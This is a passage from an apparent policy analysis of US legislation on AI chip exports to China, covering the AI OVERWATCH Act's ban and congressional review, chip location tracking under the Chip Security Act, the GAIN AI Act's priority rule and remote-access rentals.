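Six cases can't establish how often each device works. All six are famous fights, and open conflicts are more likely to become famous. If a president quietly gave up an idea after talking to a committee chair, there may be no vote to study, so the sample probably understates the power of holds and reviews. Only one case involves a flat prohibition, which failed, and the satellite law is also the only example of its kind. Three of the six cases depend largely on decisions by Trump, who may be more willing than other presidents to defy Congress. The cases also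 differ in what was at stake, from Soviet emigration to aluminum prices.

The claim about joint resolutions of disapproval has the firmest support because it rests on the veto rule as well as past cases. A president can veto the resolution, and more than a third of either house can then sustain the veto. The cases also show that Congress can take away a president's discretion over exports to China for more than a decade, as it did with satellites. A president can still trade licenses for a security promise under such a law, as Clinton did in 2000. And a foreign government can reject benefits it wanted when Congress attaches conditions to them, as the Soviet Union did in 1975.

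## How would a ban and a congressional review of chip sales work?

The AI OVERWATCH Act combines the weakest and strongest tools that Congress tried on earlier presidents, a review and a ban. Chips of about the H200's class could be exported to China after a congressional review modeled on the one for arms sales. The act would ban exports to China of more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models.

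Representative Brian Mast introduced the bill in December 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which he chairs, approved a tougher version 42–2 in January 2026. In June he offered a text with the same design, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It would add section 1758A to the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Senators and negotiators have since rewritten important parts, but the June amendment shows most fully how the ban and the review would work together.

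### Which chips would it cover?

Subsection (a) sorts chips into two groups. A chip is a covered chip if BIS already lists it among the advanced chips that need a license, if it works much like a listed chip, or if it reaches any of these thresholds:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800
- a TPP of 2,400 and a performance density of 1.6
- a TPP of 1,600 and a performance density of 3.2
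- a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, a bandwidth of 1,100 for connections to other chips, or 1,700 for the two together

Performance density is roughly the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It is used to cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine to match a large one. Because the numbers would be in the statute, BIS could not exempt a chip by removing it from the agency's own list.

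A covered chip is a restricted chip if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. It is also a restricted chip if a company first marketed it after 1 January 2026 and it reaches any of the first three thresholds in the list.

| Chip | TPP | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | Covered | Memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second |
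| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | Covered | Density of about 19, just under the limit of 21 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | Covered | TPP just under the limit of 21,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | Restricted | TPP over 21,000 |
| A new chip launched in 2027 | 5,000 | Restricted | Marketed after 1 January 2026 |

The limit of 21,000 also appears in the BIS rule of January 2026, and it allows the two chips that the administration had already decided to sell. The date test exists because Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under an earlier limit. But it would also ban a new chip with less than a third of the H200's performance while the H200 stayed on sale.

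The date test also has a gap because it leaves out the memory thresholds. A company could still design a new chip with a TPP just under 2,400 and very fast memory, which would in effect be another H20. The chip would count as covered, and BIS could license it after notifying Congress. Such chips are more useful than their TPP suggests, because the speed of running a finished AI model often depends on memory.

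The act exempts chips that companies neither design nor market for data centers, such as gaming processors. It covers sales to any company that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is, so Alibaba could not avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus others under US arms restrictions that the secretary of state may designate. Subsection (b) also forbids general licenses, which approve a whole class of sales at once, so BIS would have to decide each application separately.

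### What would BIS have to certify?

Under subsection (c), BIS would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days before it licensed a covered chip for a country of concern. The committees would receive the application and the proposed license, including the number of chips, the buyer and the conditions. BIS would also have to certify four things and supply its analysis:

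- The license has enforceable safeguards to ensure that the buyer has not supported and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and the US government has no information to the contrary.
- The sale will not harm the US defense industrial base, including the supply of chips and their components to US buyers.
- The sale will not harm the US lead over China in total computing capacity.
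- The sale will not harm US national security.

BIS would struggle to honestly give the first certification for some of the largest customers, such as Alibaba and Tencent. It would have to certify that the government has no information of the kind the Pentagon acted on when it listed both as military companies.

The third depends on how BIS interprets it. Any H200 that goes to China adds to Chinese capacity, so a strict interpretation would rule out every sale. But 100,000 chips are a small share of what US companies own, so an official who wanted to approve the sale could call the effect negligible.

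Courts are unlikely to settle such questions, because ECRA's exemption from most judicial review would also cover the new section. An official who knowingly gave Congress a false certification could in theory be prosecuted, but the Justice Department, which would have to bring the case, also answers to the president. The certifications would restrain an administration mainly by requiring named officials to defend a sale in writing.

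### A license for 100,000 H200s

Suppose Nvidia applies to sell 100,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, and BIS and the other departments agree. BIS sends its notice on Monday, 1 March 2027. It can issue the license on 31 March unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution against the sale before then.

A member introduces a resolution that names the buyer and the quantity, the only licensing information the act would allow it to contain. If everyone votes, the resolution needs 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate. In practice it needs 60 in the Senate, because the June amendment has no special procedure to stop a filibuster. In 2019, 57 senators opposed the administration over Rusal, three short of that threshold. The amendment also has no way to force the resolution out of committee.

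If both houses pass the resolution and the president vetoes it, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators when all members vote. The veto therefore stands if 34 senators or 146 representatives support the president, even if everyone else in Congress opposes the sale.

The timing makes this even harder. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If Congress delivers the resolution on Wednesday, 17 March, the president can wait until Monday, 29 March, to veto it. Both houses would then have only 30 March to override the veto. If Congress delivers the resolution any later, a president who uses the full ten days can leave too little time for an override, without needing those 34 senators to sustain the veto.

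Congress could still pass an ordinary law against the sale after BIS had issued the license, but by then Nvidia might have shipped the chips. For notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, BIS must wait 60 days before approving a license, because Congress takes a long recess. But the amendment lengthens only the notice period. A separate clause still gives Congress 30 days to enact a joint resolution, so one enacted on day 45 would miss the deadline. This looks like a drafting mistake. Even after the deadline, a resolution worded as an outright ban would bind BIS as an ordinary law.

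A president could also send Congress many notices at once. The act sets no minimum size for a sale, so BIS could split the 100,000 chips among ten licenses. Congress would then have to pass ten resolutions, or combine them in one measure and argue about whether that was allowed. The ban on general licenses creates more work for both BIS and Congress.

The review would still limit a president. Unlike the arms-sale law, the June amendment has no emergency exception. A president could not promise Xi H200s at a summit and have BIS license them the following week. Khawam argues that the procedure would make an administration use political capital on every controversial sale. That seems right for the first few licenses, but Congress and the press may have stopped paying attention by the twentieth.

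### A license for 100,000 Blackwell chips

Now suppose the buyer wants 100,000 B200s. Under subsection (g), BIS "shall deny all licenses" for restricted chips to countries of concern. Congress gets no notice because it has nothing to review, and the president's support for the sale makes no legal difference.

The statute would close the existing legal ways around a control. BIS could not drop the license requirement, because the statute would impose it, and could not raise the limit of 21,000 for at least two years. The amendment has no national-interest waiver. Selling through a foreign subsidiary would not avoid the control, because the act goes by the ultimate parent company.

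To sell Blackwell chips under a ban, the president would need Congress to change the law, which takes a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Forty-one senators could therefore keep the ban in place by refusing to end debate. In the H200 case, by contrast, 34 senators were enough to let a sale go ahead.

A statutory ban still depends on the administration to enforce it. Congress banned TikTok from January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it, and Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for about a year while he arranged a sale. The same approach would be riskier with chips. Exporting controlled goods without a valid license is a crime, and a later administration could prosecute a company that had relied on a president's promise not to enforce the ban, so Nvidia's lawyers would probably advise against shipping. "Shall deny" is also the kind of clear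 command that Dong thinks judges could enforce despite ECRA's limits on judicial review, if someone with standing sued.

A larger gap in the ban is remote access. The ban applies only when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting computing time on Blackwell chips in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of this gap in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and other listed countries. But a president can have BIS withdraw that rule.

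### Existing licenses, the freeze and US cloud companies

Subsection (d) would end every license for covered chips that BIS had granted to buyers from countries of concern before the act became law. Nvidia and AMD would lose any approvals they had not yet used.

Under subsection (e), BIS would then have to refuse new applications within one business day. This would continue until 14 days after the commerce secretary sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy must assess, among other things, whether China would cut back its own chip development if it could buy American chips. David Sacks had made roughly that argument for sales, so the administration would have to set out its evidence.

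The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy. An administration that wanted to sell could have the strategy ready on the day the act became law, accept applications two weeks later and issue its first license after the 30-day notice, so the interruption could be as short as 44 days. The freeze could also last indefinitely if an administration that disliked the sales withheld the strategy.

BIS could not change the statutory definitions of covered and restricted chips until 24 months after submitting the strategy. After that, a change would need a majority vote of the interagency Operating Committee, 30 days' consultation with Congress, an updated strategy and no adverse effect on national security. A president could still press the departments to vote for a change, but BIS could no longer make one alone.

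Subsection (h) loosens the controls for American cloud companies. A "trusted United States person" could send covered chips to its own data centers in most countries without the usual licenses. To qualify, a company would need to meet security standards, keep at least half of its computing capacity in the United States and check its customers. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. The exemption doesn't extend to China or to other countries under US arms restrictions, so a president couldn't offer it to Beijing as a concession. It addresses a complaint from industry that controls push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers. BIS has since included a similar exemption in its November rule, which requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States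 that meet reporting requirements.

### Does it invade the president's foreign affairs power?

Khawam recounts that when someone on social media called the bill an assault on presidential authority, Sacks replied "Correct." The legal objection starts from Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president responsible for negotiating with other countries. Chip exports have become part of those negotiations. If Congress forbids the concession that China most wants, it limits what the president can usefully discuss, and a 30-day notice could expose the terms of a deal before it is finished. The Supreme Court has also held that some foreign affairs powers belong to the president alone. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), it struck down part of a passport law that interfered with the president's power to recognize foreign governments.

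The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, which includes exports, and Congress can take back powers it has delegated. Khawam points out that since 1949 Congress has passed four comprehensive laws on exports with both civil and military uses. Even *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), which presidents like to cite for broad foreign affairs powers, upheld an arms embargo that Congress had authorized in advance.

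Flat bans on exports also have a long history. Congress stopped nearly all American exports with the Embargo Act of 1807. Khawam's modern example is section 40 of the arms export law, which bars weapons sales to state sponsors of terrorism. The president can waive that ban for essential national security reasons.

The review procedure is also legally sound because it uses the same kind of joint resolution that Congress adopted for arms sales after *INS v. Chadha*. The Court in *Chadha* also distinguished legislative vetoes from laws that only require the executive to report to Congress and wait before acting. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) defends the bill by noting that Congress has reviewed arms sales since 1976. Khawam notes that no court has struck down the joint-resolution procedure.

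The act's requirement that a majority of the Operating Committee vote for any change to the thresholds is more open to challenge, because it would let the president's subordinates block a change the president wanted. A president who believes that the Constitution gives the president all executive power might refuse to accept that. The dispute would probably stay theoretical, because a president can replace officials who vote against the change.

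Congress has a much stronger case on the main point. The act would still let the president negotiate about Blackwell chips, and even promise to ask Congress for permission to sell them, but he would no longer have the power to deliver them without that permission.

### What changed between the first bill and the defense bill?

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), did not ban any chips outright, so Blackwells would have gone through the same review as H200s. But it made the review easier for Congress to use. It borrowed the Senate's fast-track procedure for arms sales, which prevents a filibuster, and gave a resolution priority in the House once a committee had reported it. Mast's June amendment has the ban but not the fast track.

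The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* of April 2026, by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, also dropped the resolution. It keeps the thresholds, the certifications and the ban, but subsection (c)(3) requires only that BIS wait 30 days. Dropping the resolution changes little, because Congress can already pass a joint resolution on any subject at any time, and the House text, which had no fast track, added little to that power.

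| Version | Blackwell-class chips | H200-class chips | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | Same review as the H200 | License after 30 days' notice | Fast-track joint resolution |
| House amendment, June 2026 | Ban with no end date | License after 30 days' notice | Joint resolution, no fast track |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Ban with no end date | License after 30 days' notice | Notice only |
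| Senate amendment, July 2026 | Ban for 18 months | License after new certifications | Receives the certifications |
| Negotiated defense bill, December 2026 | Ban, reportedly for at least 18 months | China's share capped at 50% of US shipments | No vote mentioned in press reports |

In July, Banks got a new version into a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill. According to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report he reposted, it shortened the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. The change is bigger than that, because the ban in the House amendment and the April Senate bill has no end date. The "two years" is probably the 24-month lock on the thresholds. After that, BIS could raise the limit and release some chips, but only with the committee vote and the other steps. Under the July version, the ban would lapse after 18 months without any of those steps.

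The certifications also became easier to give. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, lists the new ones: the exports will not undermine US supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on end users or give unauthorized parties remote access. These closely follow what exporters already have to promise under the January BIS rule, and the office says the bill codifies that rule's controls. BIS would already have paperwork from Nvidia to support each point. The summary no longer mentions certifying that the government has no information linking the buyer to China's military, which was the hardest certification in the House text to give for Alibaba or Tencent. It also doesn't mention ending existing licenses.

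House Republicans published the negotiated text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December 2026. Besides defense, the bill covers the State Department, intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. A president can't veto one clause of a bill, so rejecting the chip provisions would mean vetoing the whole bill.

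*В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes two chip provisions. The first would require BIS to refuse all licenses for the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern. The report lists Belarus among these countries, though the June amendment would have covered it only if the secretary of state designated it. The second provision would cap total shipments of the relevant chips to China and Macau at 50% of shipments to customers for use in the United States. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), published a few days earlier, put the length of the ban at 18 months or more.

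Neither report mentions a waiver. If the final law includes one, the strength of the ban will depend on the waiver's wording. If the president could waive the ban simply by finding that doing so is in the national interest, the decision would remain with the president, as it did for satellite launches in the 1990s.

The 50% cap repeats a condition of the January rule, but a president could no longer raise it by having BIS publish a new rule. Khawam estimates that the rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, which implies US shipments of about 1.8 million. BIS had already approved more than 879,000 chips by May 2026. If companies shipped all of them, a president would have almost nothing left to offer in this class. Each further 100,000 chips for China would require another 200,000 shipments to US customers, who increasingly want newer models. The cap limits shipments,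 so unused licenses would not count against it, and for now there is more room than the approvals suggest.

By setting a cap, Congress also consents to sales below it. In January 2026 the committee voted to cancel the H200 licenses and require a review of each new one. By December, if the press reports are complete, Congress was preparing to accept a limited number of H200 sales and temporarily ban Blackwell sales. Supporters can describe both the limit and the ban as Trump's own policy. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, had already described the Senate bill's ban as codifying his prohibition on exports of the most capable chips.

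### What does an 18-month ban mean for a president who can wait?

If Trump signs the defense bill in late December 2026 and the ban begins then, the 18-month ban will end in late June 2028. His term ends on 20 January 2029, so he would have almost seven months in which BIS could again license Blackwells on his instructions. If the ban had not been cut from 24 months to 18, he would have had less than one month.

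The president could use that freedom to negotiate before the ban ends. In 2027 he could tell Beijing that BIS will approve Blackwell licenses from July 2028 if China accepts certain commitments now. The statute only forbids BIS to issue the licenses during the ban and doesn't prevent a president from discussing later approvals.

Beijing would have reasons to place less value on such an offer. Congress could extend the ban in the defense bill due in December 2027. A president could veto the whole bill to prevent that, but doing so would seriously damage the president politically. Nvidia would also need time to make and ship a large order, and the next president could revoke any license that Nvidia had not finished using by January 2029.

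The offer would also lose value during the wait. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200 but will be an older product by mid-2028, and Chinese companies will have had another 18 months to improve their own chips. A president could offer newer chips by then, since the ban covers every chip above the limit and would expire for all of them at once. But computing power that arrives in 2028 can't meet the needs Chinese companies have in 2027.

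Until the ban expires, a president who wants to sell Blackwells needs Congress to pass a law allowing it. After that, members of Congress who want to stop the sales would have to pass a law themselves, probably with two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

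## What would chip tracking and priority for US buyers require of a president?

The AI OVERWATCH Act would determine which chips BIS can license for China. Other bills cover where a chip goes after it is sold, whether American customers get chips first, and whether a Chinese company can rent the same computing power abroad. These bills mostly leave the president more freedom than a ban would, but they could change what a promise of chips is worth to Beijing.

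### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Republican Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. The act targets smuggling, which can continue even if BIS refuses every license for Blackwell chips to China. A front company in Malaysia, for example, can order the chips for a local data center and send them on. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances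 in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

Huizenga offered a revised House text in June 2026 as an amendment to the defense bill. It would require a "chip security mechanism" for any advanced data-center chip exported to a foreign country, including a close ally. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which means China, another country under a US arms embargo, or any country that Commerce adds. The duty would fall on companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, and not on TSMC, which only makes them.

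Commerce could accept several kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US company that controls and maintains them or another company that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks that time how long a chip takes to answer a signal
- any other method that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

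The requirements can vary by region and company. For example, Commerce could accept a written statement from an American cloud company in Ireland but demand audits and signal checks from a new company in Malaysia.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could move evidence before the inspectors arrive. But the law would only set a minimum, and Commerce could still require surprise inspections in its rule.

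### How a chip can show where it is

Satellite positioning works for phones, but AI chips need another method. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes one that uses servers at known locations. A server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a private key built into its hardware, so another machine can't answer in its place. The server measures how long the answer takes.

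Suppose a company says its chip is in Johor, just across the Malaysian border from Singapore. A server in Singapore can check this by sending the chip a request and timing the answer. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer arrives after two milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 400 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometers of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a smuggler can lengthen that time but can't shorten it.

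A quick response is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow response is harder to interpret, because the network may be congested. A chip that doesn't respond at all may be in China, but it may also be broken or switched off, so someone has to follow up.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, of about 20 miles at best. Either is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in an Alibaba data center or a military laboratory in the same city.

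Nvidia already has a chip-tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. It uses data from servers and the delay in their communications, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date.

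### How the tracking bill became weaker

Rehman finds that the March 2026 committee text set longer deadlines than the original bill. The June amendment kept those deadlines and loosened the bill further.

| | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Required | Required | Optional |
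| Deadline to assess better mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Must Commerce then require the better ones? | Yes | No | No |

The versions of the bill also differ on when a company must report. The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) required a report when a company had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was with another user, or had been tampered with. The committee text required one whenever a mechanism still failed, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that nobody had diverted the chip. This would catch more cases, since a company has no credible information about where a chip went if the chip simply stops responding. But under the June amendment, Commerce's final rule only "may include" such a duty.

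The June text also changed how much verification Commerce must require. Under the committee text, Commerce had to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires this only as far as it is consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself will send to Congress, so Commerce could limit its obligation by recommending little.

Those recommendations would be due 210 days after the act became law, a proposed rule after 270 days, and the final rule after a year. If Trump signs the defense bill in late December 2026 and these deadlines stay in the bill, they would fall in late July, late September and late December 2027. Tracking would then begin about six months before the 18-month ban on Blackwell sales ends. Better mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to require them.

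Commerce could also waive any of the requirements, but only if it found that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from untracked foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days in advance. A president who only wanted to please Beijing would have trouble making those findings honestly, but courts would probably not check them because the amendment applies ECRA's exemption from most judicial review.

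Less is known about the negotiated defense bill. Faisal reported on 4 December, four days before House Republicans published the text, that the bill would direct Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. If the law offers that choice, Commerce could require only inventory monitoring and never location tracking. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that the Senate's package of amendments included Cotton's version, which would make exporters notify the government of diversion or tampering. Neither report says which deadlines, reporting duty or waiver the negotiators chose.

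Under the June text, a president would have to let Commerce write a tracking rule within a year, but the rule could be weak. Commerce could accept company statements, leave out the reporting duty and never require anything better.

### Do the industry's objections hold up?

In September 2026, a group of trade associations led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep the bill out of the NDAA. They argued that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control over American technology is harmful", according to Roll Call. Other objections concern privacy, security and cost.

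On privacy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check reveals nothing about the models a chip trains or the data it processes. Companies already collect more revealing information, such as power use, which can show when a customer is training a model. The group also says companies would hold the location data and alert the government only if they found a problem. This is too reassuring, at least for the June text, which would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and make companies supply the information.

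Some critics fear that tracking will lead to a "kill switch" that turns chips off remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill forbids one, but its wording is weaker: nothing in the act should be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. The clause doesn't stop Commerce from using some other legal power to require a kill switch.

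The industry's best objection to chip tracking is foreign distrust, because buyers can act on a suspicion whether or not it is true. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A tracking law would make it harder to reassure Chinese buyers, and perhaps Indian or Saudi buyers too.

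Supporters answer that tracking would allow more exports. According to the 2025 bill, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), tracking could lead to more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. The June amendment requires Commerce to include in its report any recommendations for loosening controls on chips with tracking. Looser controls would benefit a country whose companies now wait months for licenses, but a country that already gets all the chips it wants would only face extra checks.

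The cost to the government is small. In its estimate for the committee text, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) expected BIS to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It also expected new mandates to cost companies less than $214 million a year. That figure excludes what may be the main expense, putting mechanisms on licensed chips, because the office doesn't count conditions on an export license as mandates. This expense depends on the method, since signal checks could be delivered as a software update, while audits in dozens of countries would need inspectors.

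Trade associations have also called the technology untested at a global scale, but that argument has been weaker since Nvidia decided to require its own customers to use it. Rep. Bill Huizenga's office says in *UNANIMOUS* that the bill builds on best security practices and industry feedback, and that it supports the Trump administration's AI plan.

### Could tracking help police a limited sale?

Tracking chips doesn't forbid their sale, so a president could still offer them to Beijing in exchange for a commitment. Tracking might even make the offer easier to defend at home. If the president let a Chinese cloud company buy 100,000 H200s for two named data centers, members of Congress would ask how anyone would know if half the chips ended up with the military, and tracking might help the president answer.

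Signal checks would show whether the chips were still in roughly the right part of China. Someone would have to visit to confirm that they were in the right building, and Beijing would have to allow the visit, so on-site audits would become part of the negotiation.

The June text also suits this kind of sale poorly because it defines diversion by country. Moving a chip from a civilian data center in Hangzhou to a nearby military laboratory would not count as diversion, since the chip was already in a destination of concern. The original bill covered this case better because it required companies to report a chip that had gone to the wrong user. Commerce could fill the gap through license conditions, but it could also remove them later.

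A president could also bargain over the checks, because they can vary by region and company. If Beijing objected to American software reporting the location of chips in China, Commerce could accept audits by an agreed third party instead. That would make the sale more acceptable to China but harder to police.

Tracking would help less with a commitment on AI safety. It shows where a chip is but not what it is computing, so it couldn't reveal whether a Chinese company had trained a model it had promised not to train. Inspectors could still use a record of large groups of chips to decide where to look. Rehman argues that Commerce should have to keep such a record because the record could help verify a future treaty. The June text makes this optional.

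### What the GAIN AI Act would have required

Senator Jim Banks introduced the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, in 2025. The Senate passed it that October as part of its defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law. According to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, a chipmaker would have to certify that it had filled its outstanding US orders before it sold abroad, and it could not offer foreign buyers a better price. MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* describes the priority rule as applying to sales to countries of concern.

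An early version of the bill also declared that US policy should be to deny export licenses for the most powerful chips, including any with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H200 is far above that threshold and the H20 is below it. If BIS had followed the policy, the priority rule would have mattered mostly for weaker chips. But a president can disregard a statement of what policy should be more easily than an order to deny licenses.

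A company that made 100,000 chips a month and had US orders for 1.2 million would have a 12-month backlog. If the president promised Beijing 300,000 of its chips within half a year, the priority rule would prevent the company from getting the license, because it couldn't truthfully certify that it had filled its US orders. Even if US customers ordered no more chips, it couldn't start delivering to China until the 13th month. If they kept ordering 100,000 a month, the backlog would never shrink and the company could never deliver the chips to China.

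The company could build more capacity. If it raised production to 150,000 chips a month while US orders stayed at 100,000, it would reduce the backlog by 50,000 a month and clear it in two years.

Now suppose there is no backlog and Americans order only 80,000 of the 100,000 chips made each month. The company can certify honestly and send the other 20,000 to China. Delivering 300,000 chips to China will take 15 months, but only because of the factory's capacity. The priority rule has no effect, since the company would have filled its US orders anyway.

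The pricing rule, by contrast, restricts sales when chips are plentiful. The company may then want to sell its surplus to China at a discount, but the rule would permit the sale only if Chinese buyers paid at least the American price. During a shortage, Chinese buyers may pay more than Americans, which the rule allows.

Chips were scarce when Congress debated the bill. MacKenzie writes that in late 2024 buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, and that Huang said in 2025 that "everything's sold out". It is less clear whether a priority rule would block H200 sales now, because US customers increasingly want newer models. Much depends on whether a backlog means only orders for the same chip, in which case an older model may have none, or also includes orders for newer chips that need the same factories or memory, in which case the rule could block sales of the older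 one too.

A priority rule would make a president's promise of chips to China depend on US demand. The president could offer Beijing whatever chips American customers did not want, but the White House would not know how many that would be next year. A US cloud company could also delay a sale to a Chinese rival by placing a large order of its own. Beijing would therefore have good reason to give little in return. The rule would also stop constraining the president if US demand slumped, which is when Nvidia would be most eager for Chinese customers.

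Parts of the idea survived. The BIS rule of January 2026 makes exporters certify that sales to China won't delay US orders, but BIS can repeal it. The 50% cap in the negotiated defense bill would be harder to undo but protects US buyers less. A company that made 1.2 million chips of one model in a year could send 800,000 to US customers and 400,000 to China, and meet the cap while US buyers were still waiting for chips. One advantage of the cap for a president is that anyone can calculate how many chips are available.

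### Why does renting matter?

A ban on shipments to China doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Malaysia. Tracking wouldn't stop it either, because each chip would be where its owner said it was.

This leaves a president with a substitute concession. Suppose Congress bans Blackwell sales to China and Beijing wants 100,000 B200s. The president can't send them to Shenzhen, but BIS could license them for data centers in Malaysia and let Chinese companies rent all of them. Those companies could train many of the same models they would have trained on chips they owned.

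The BIS rule of November 2026 restricts much of this business. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia plans to apply the rule to servers worldwide. But BIS can withdraw the rule, so a president could offer to lift it as an additional trade concession unless a statute prevented that.

Faisal reports that the negotiated defense bill includes language on remote access backed by Republican Senator Dave McCormick. How much it limits a president depends on whether Congress forbids remote rentals of controlled chips or only lets BIS regulate them. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would only let BIS regulate them. It would extend ECRA to foreign users who reach controlled chips over a network, so that BIS could require licenses for rentals as it does for exports. This would settle doubts about BIS's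 legal authority, but a president could still have BIS grant the licenses. To stop a president from offering rentals as a concession, Congress would have to ban them or require BIS to deny the licenses.

Faisal also says the bill would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. If so, some form of the review in the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act survived the negotiations. The report doesn't say whether the review would cover rentals.

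Rented computing is easier to withdraw than shipped chips if China breaks a commitment in a bargain about AI. Washington could order the data centers to cut off Chinese companies, but chips already in China would keep working. A president could therefore more easily offer access in stages and continue it only while China complied. Beijing might value the access less, however, because a later president could end it even if China had complied. A statutory ban on rentals would rule out this arrangement unless Congress included a waiver.

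## How did both parties come to back the bills?

In December 2025, congressional leaders left a chip bill out of the annual defense bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. A year later, leaders of the same Congress put three chip bills into the next defense bill, including a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. Republicans controlled both houses and Trump was president throughout. Between the two decisions, Trump had approved H200 sales to China, and Nvidia had lost much of its goodwill in Washington.

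### The first objections

When the administration let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025, Representative John Moolenaar wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to object. Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that the chips would help China's military and its AI companies.

Democrats objected more loudly in August, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the proceeds. "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either," said Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the select committee's senior Democrat (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Six Democratic senators asked Trump to drop the arrangement. These objections had no legal force, and BIS issued the licenses.

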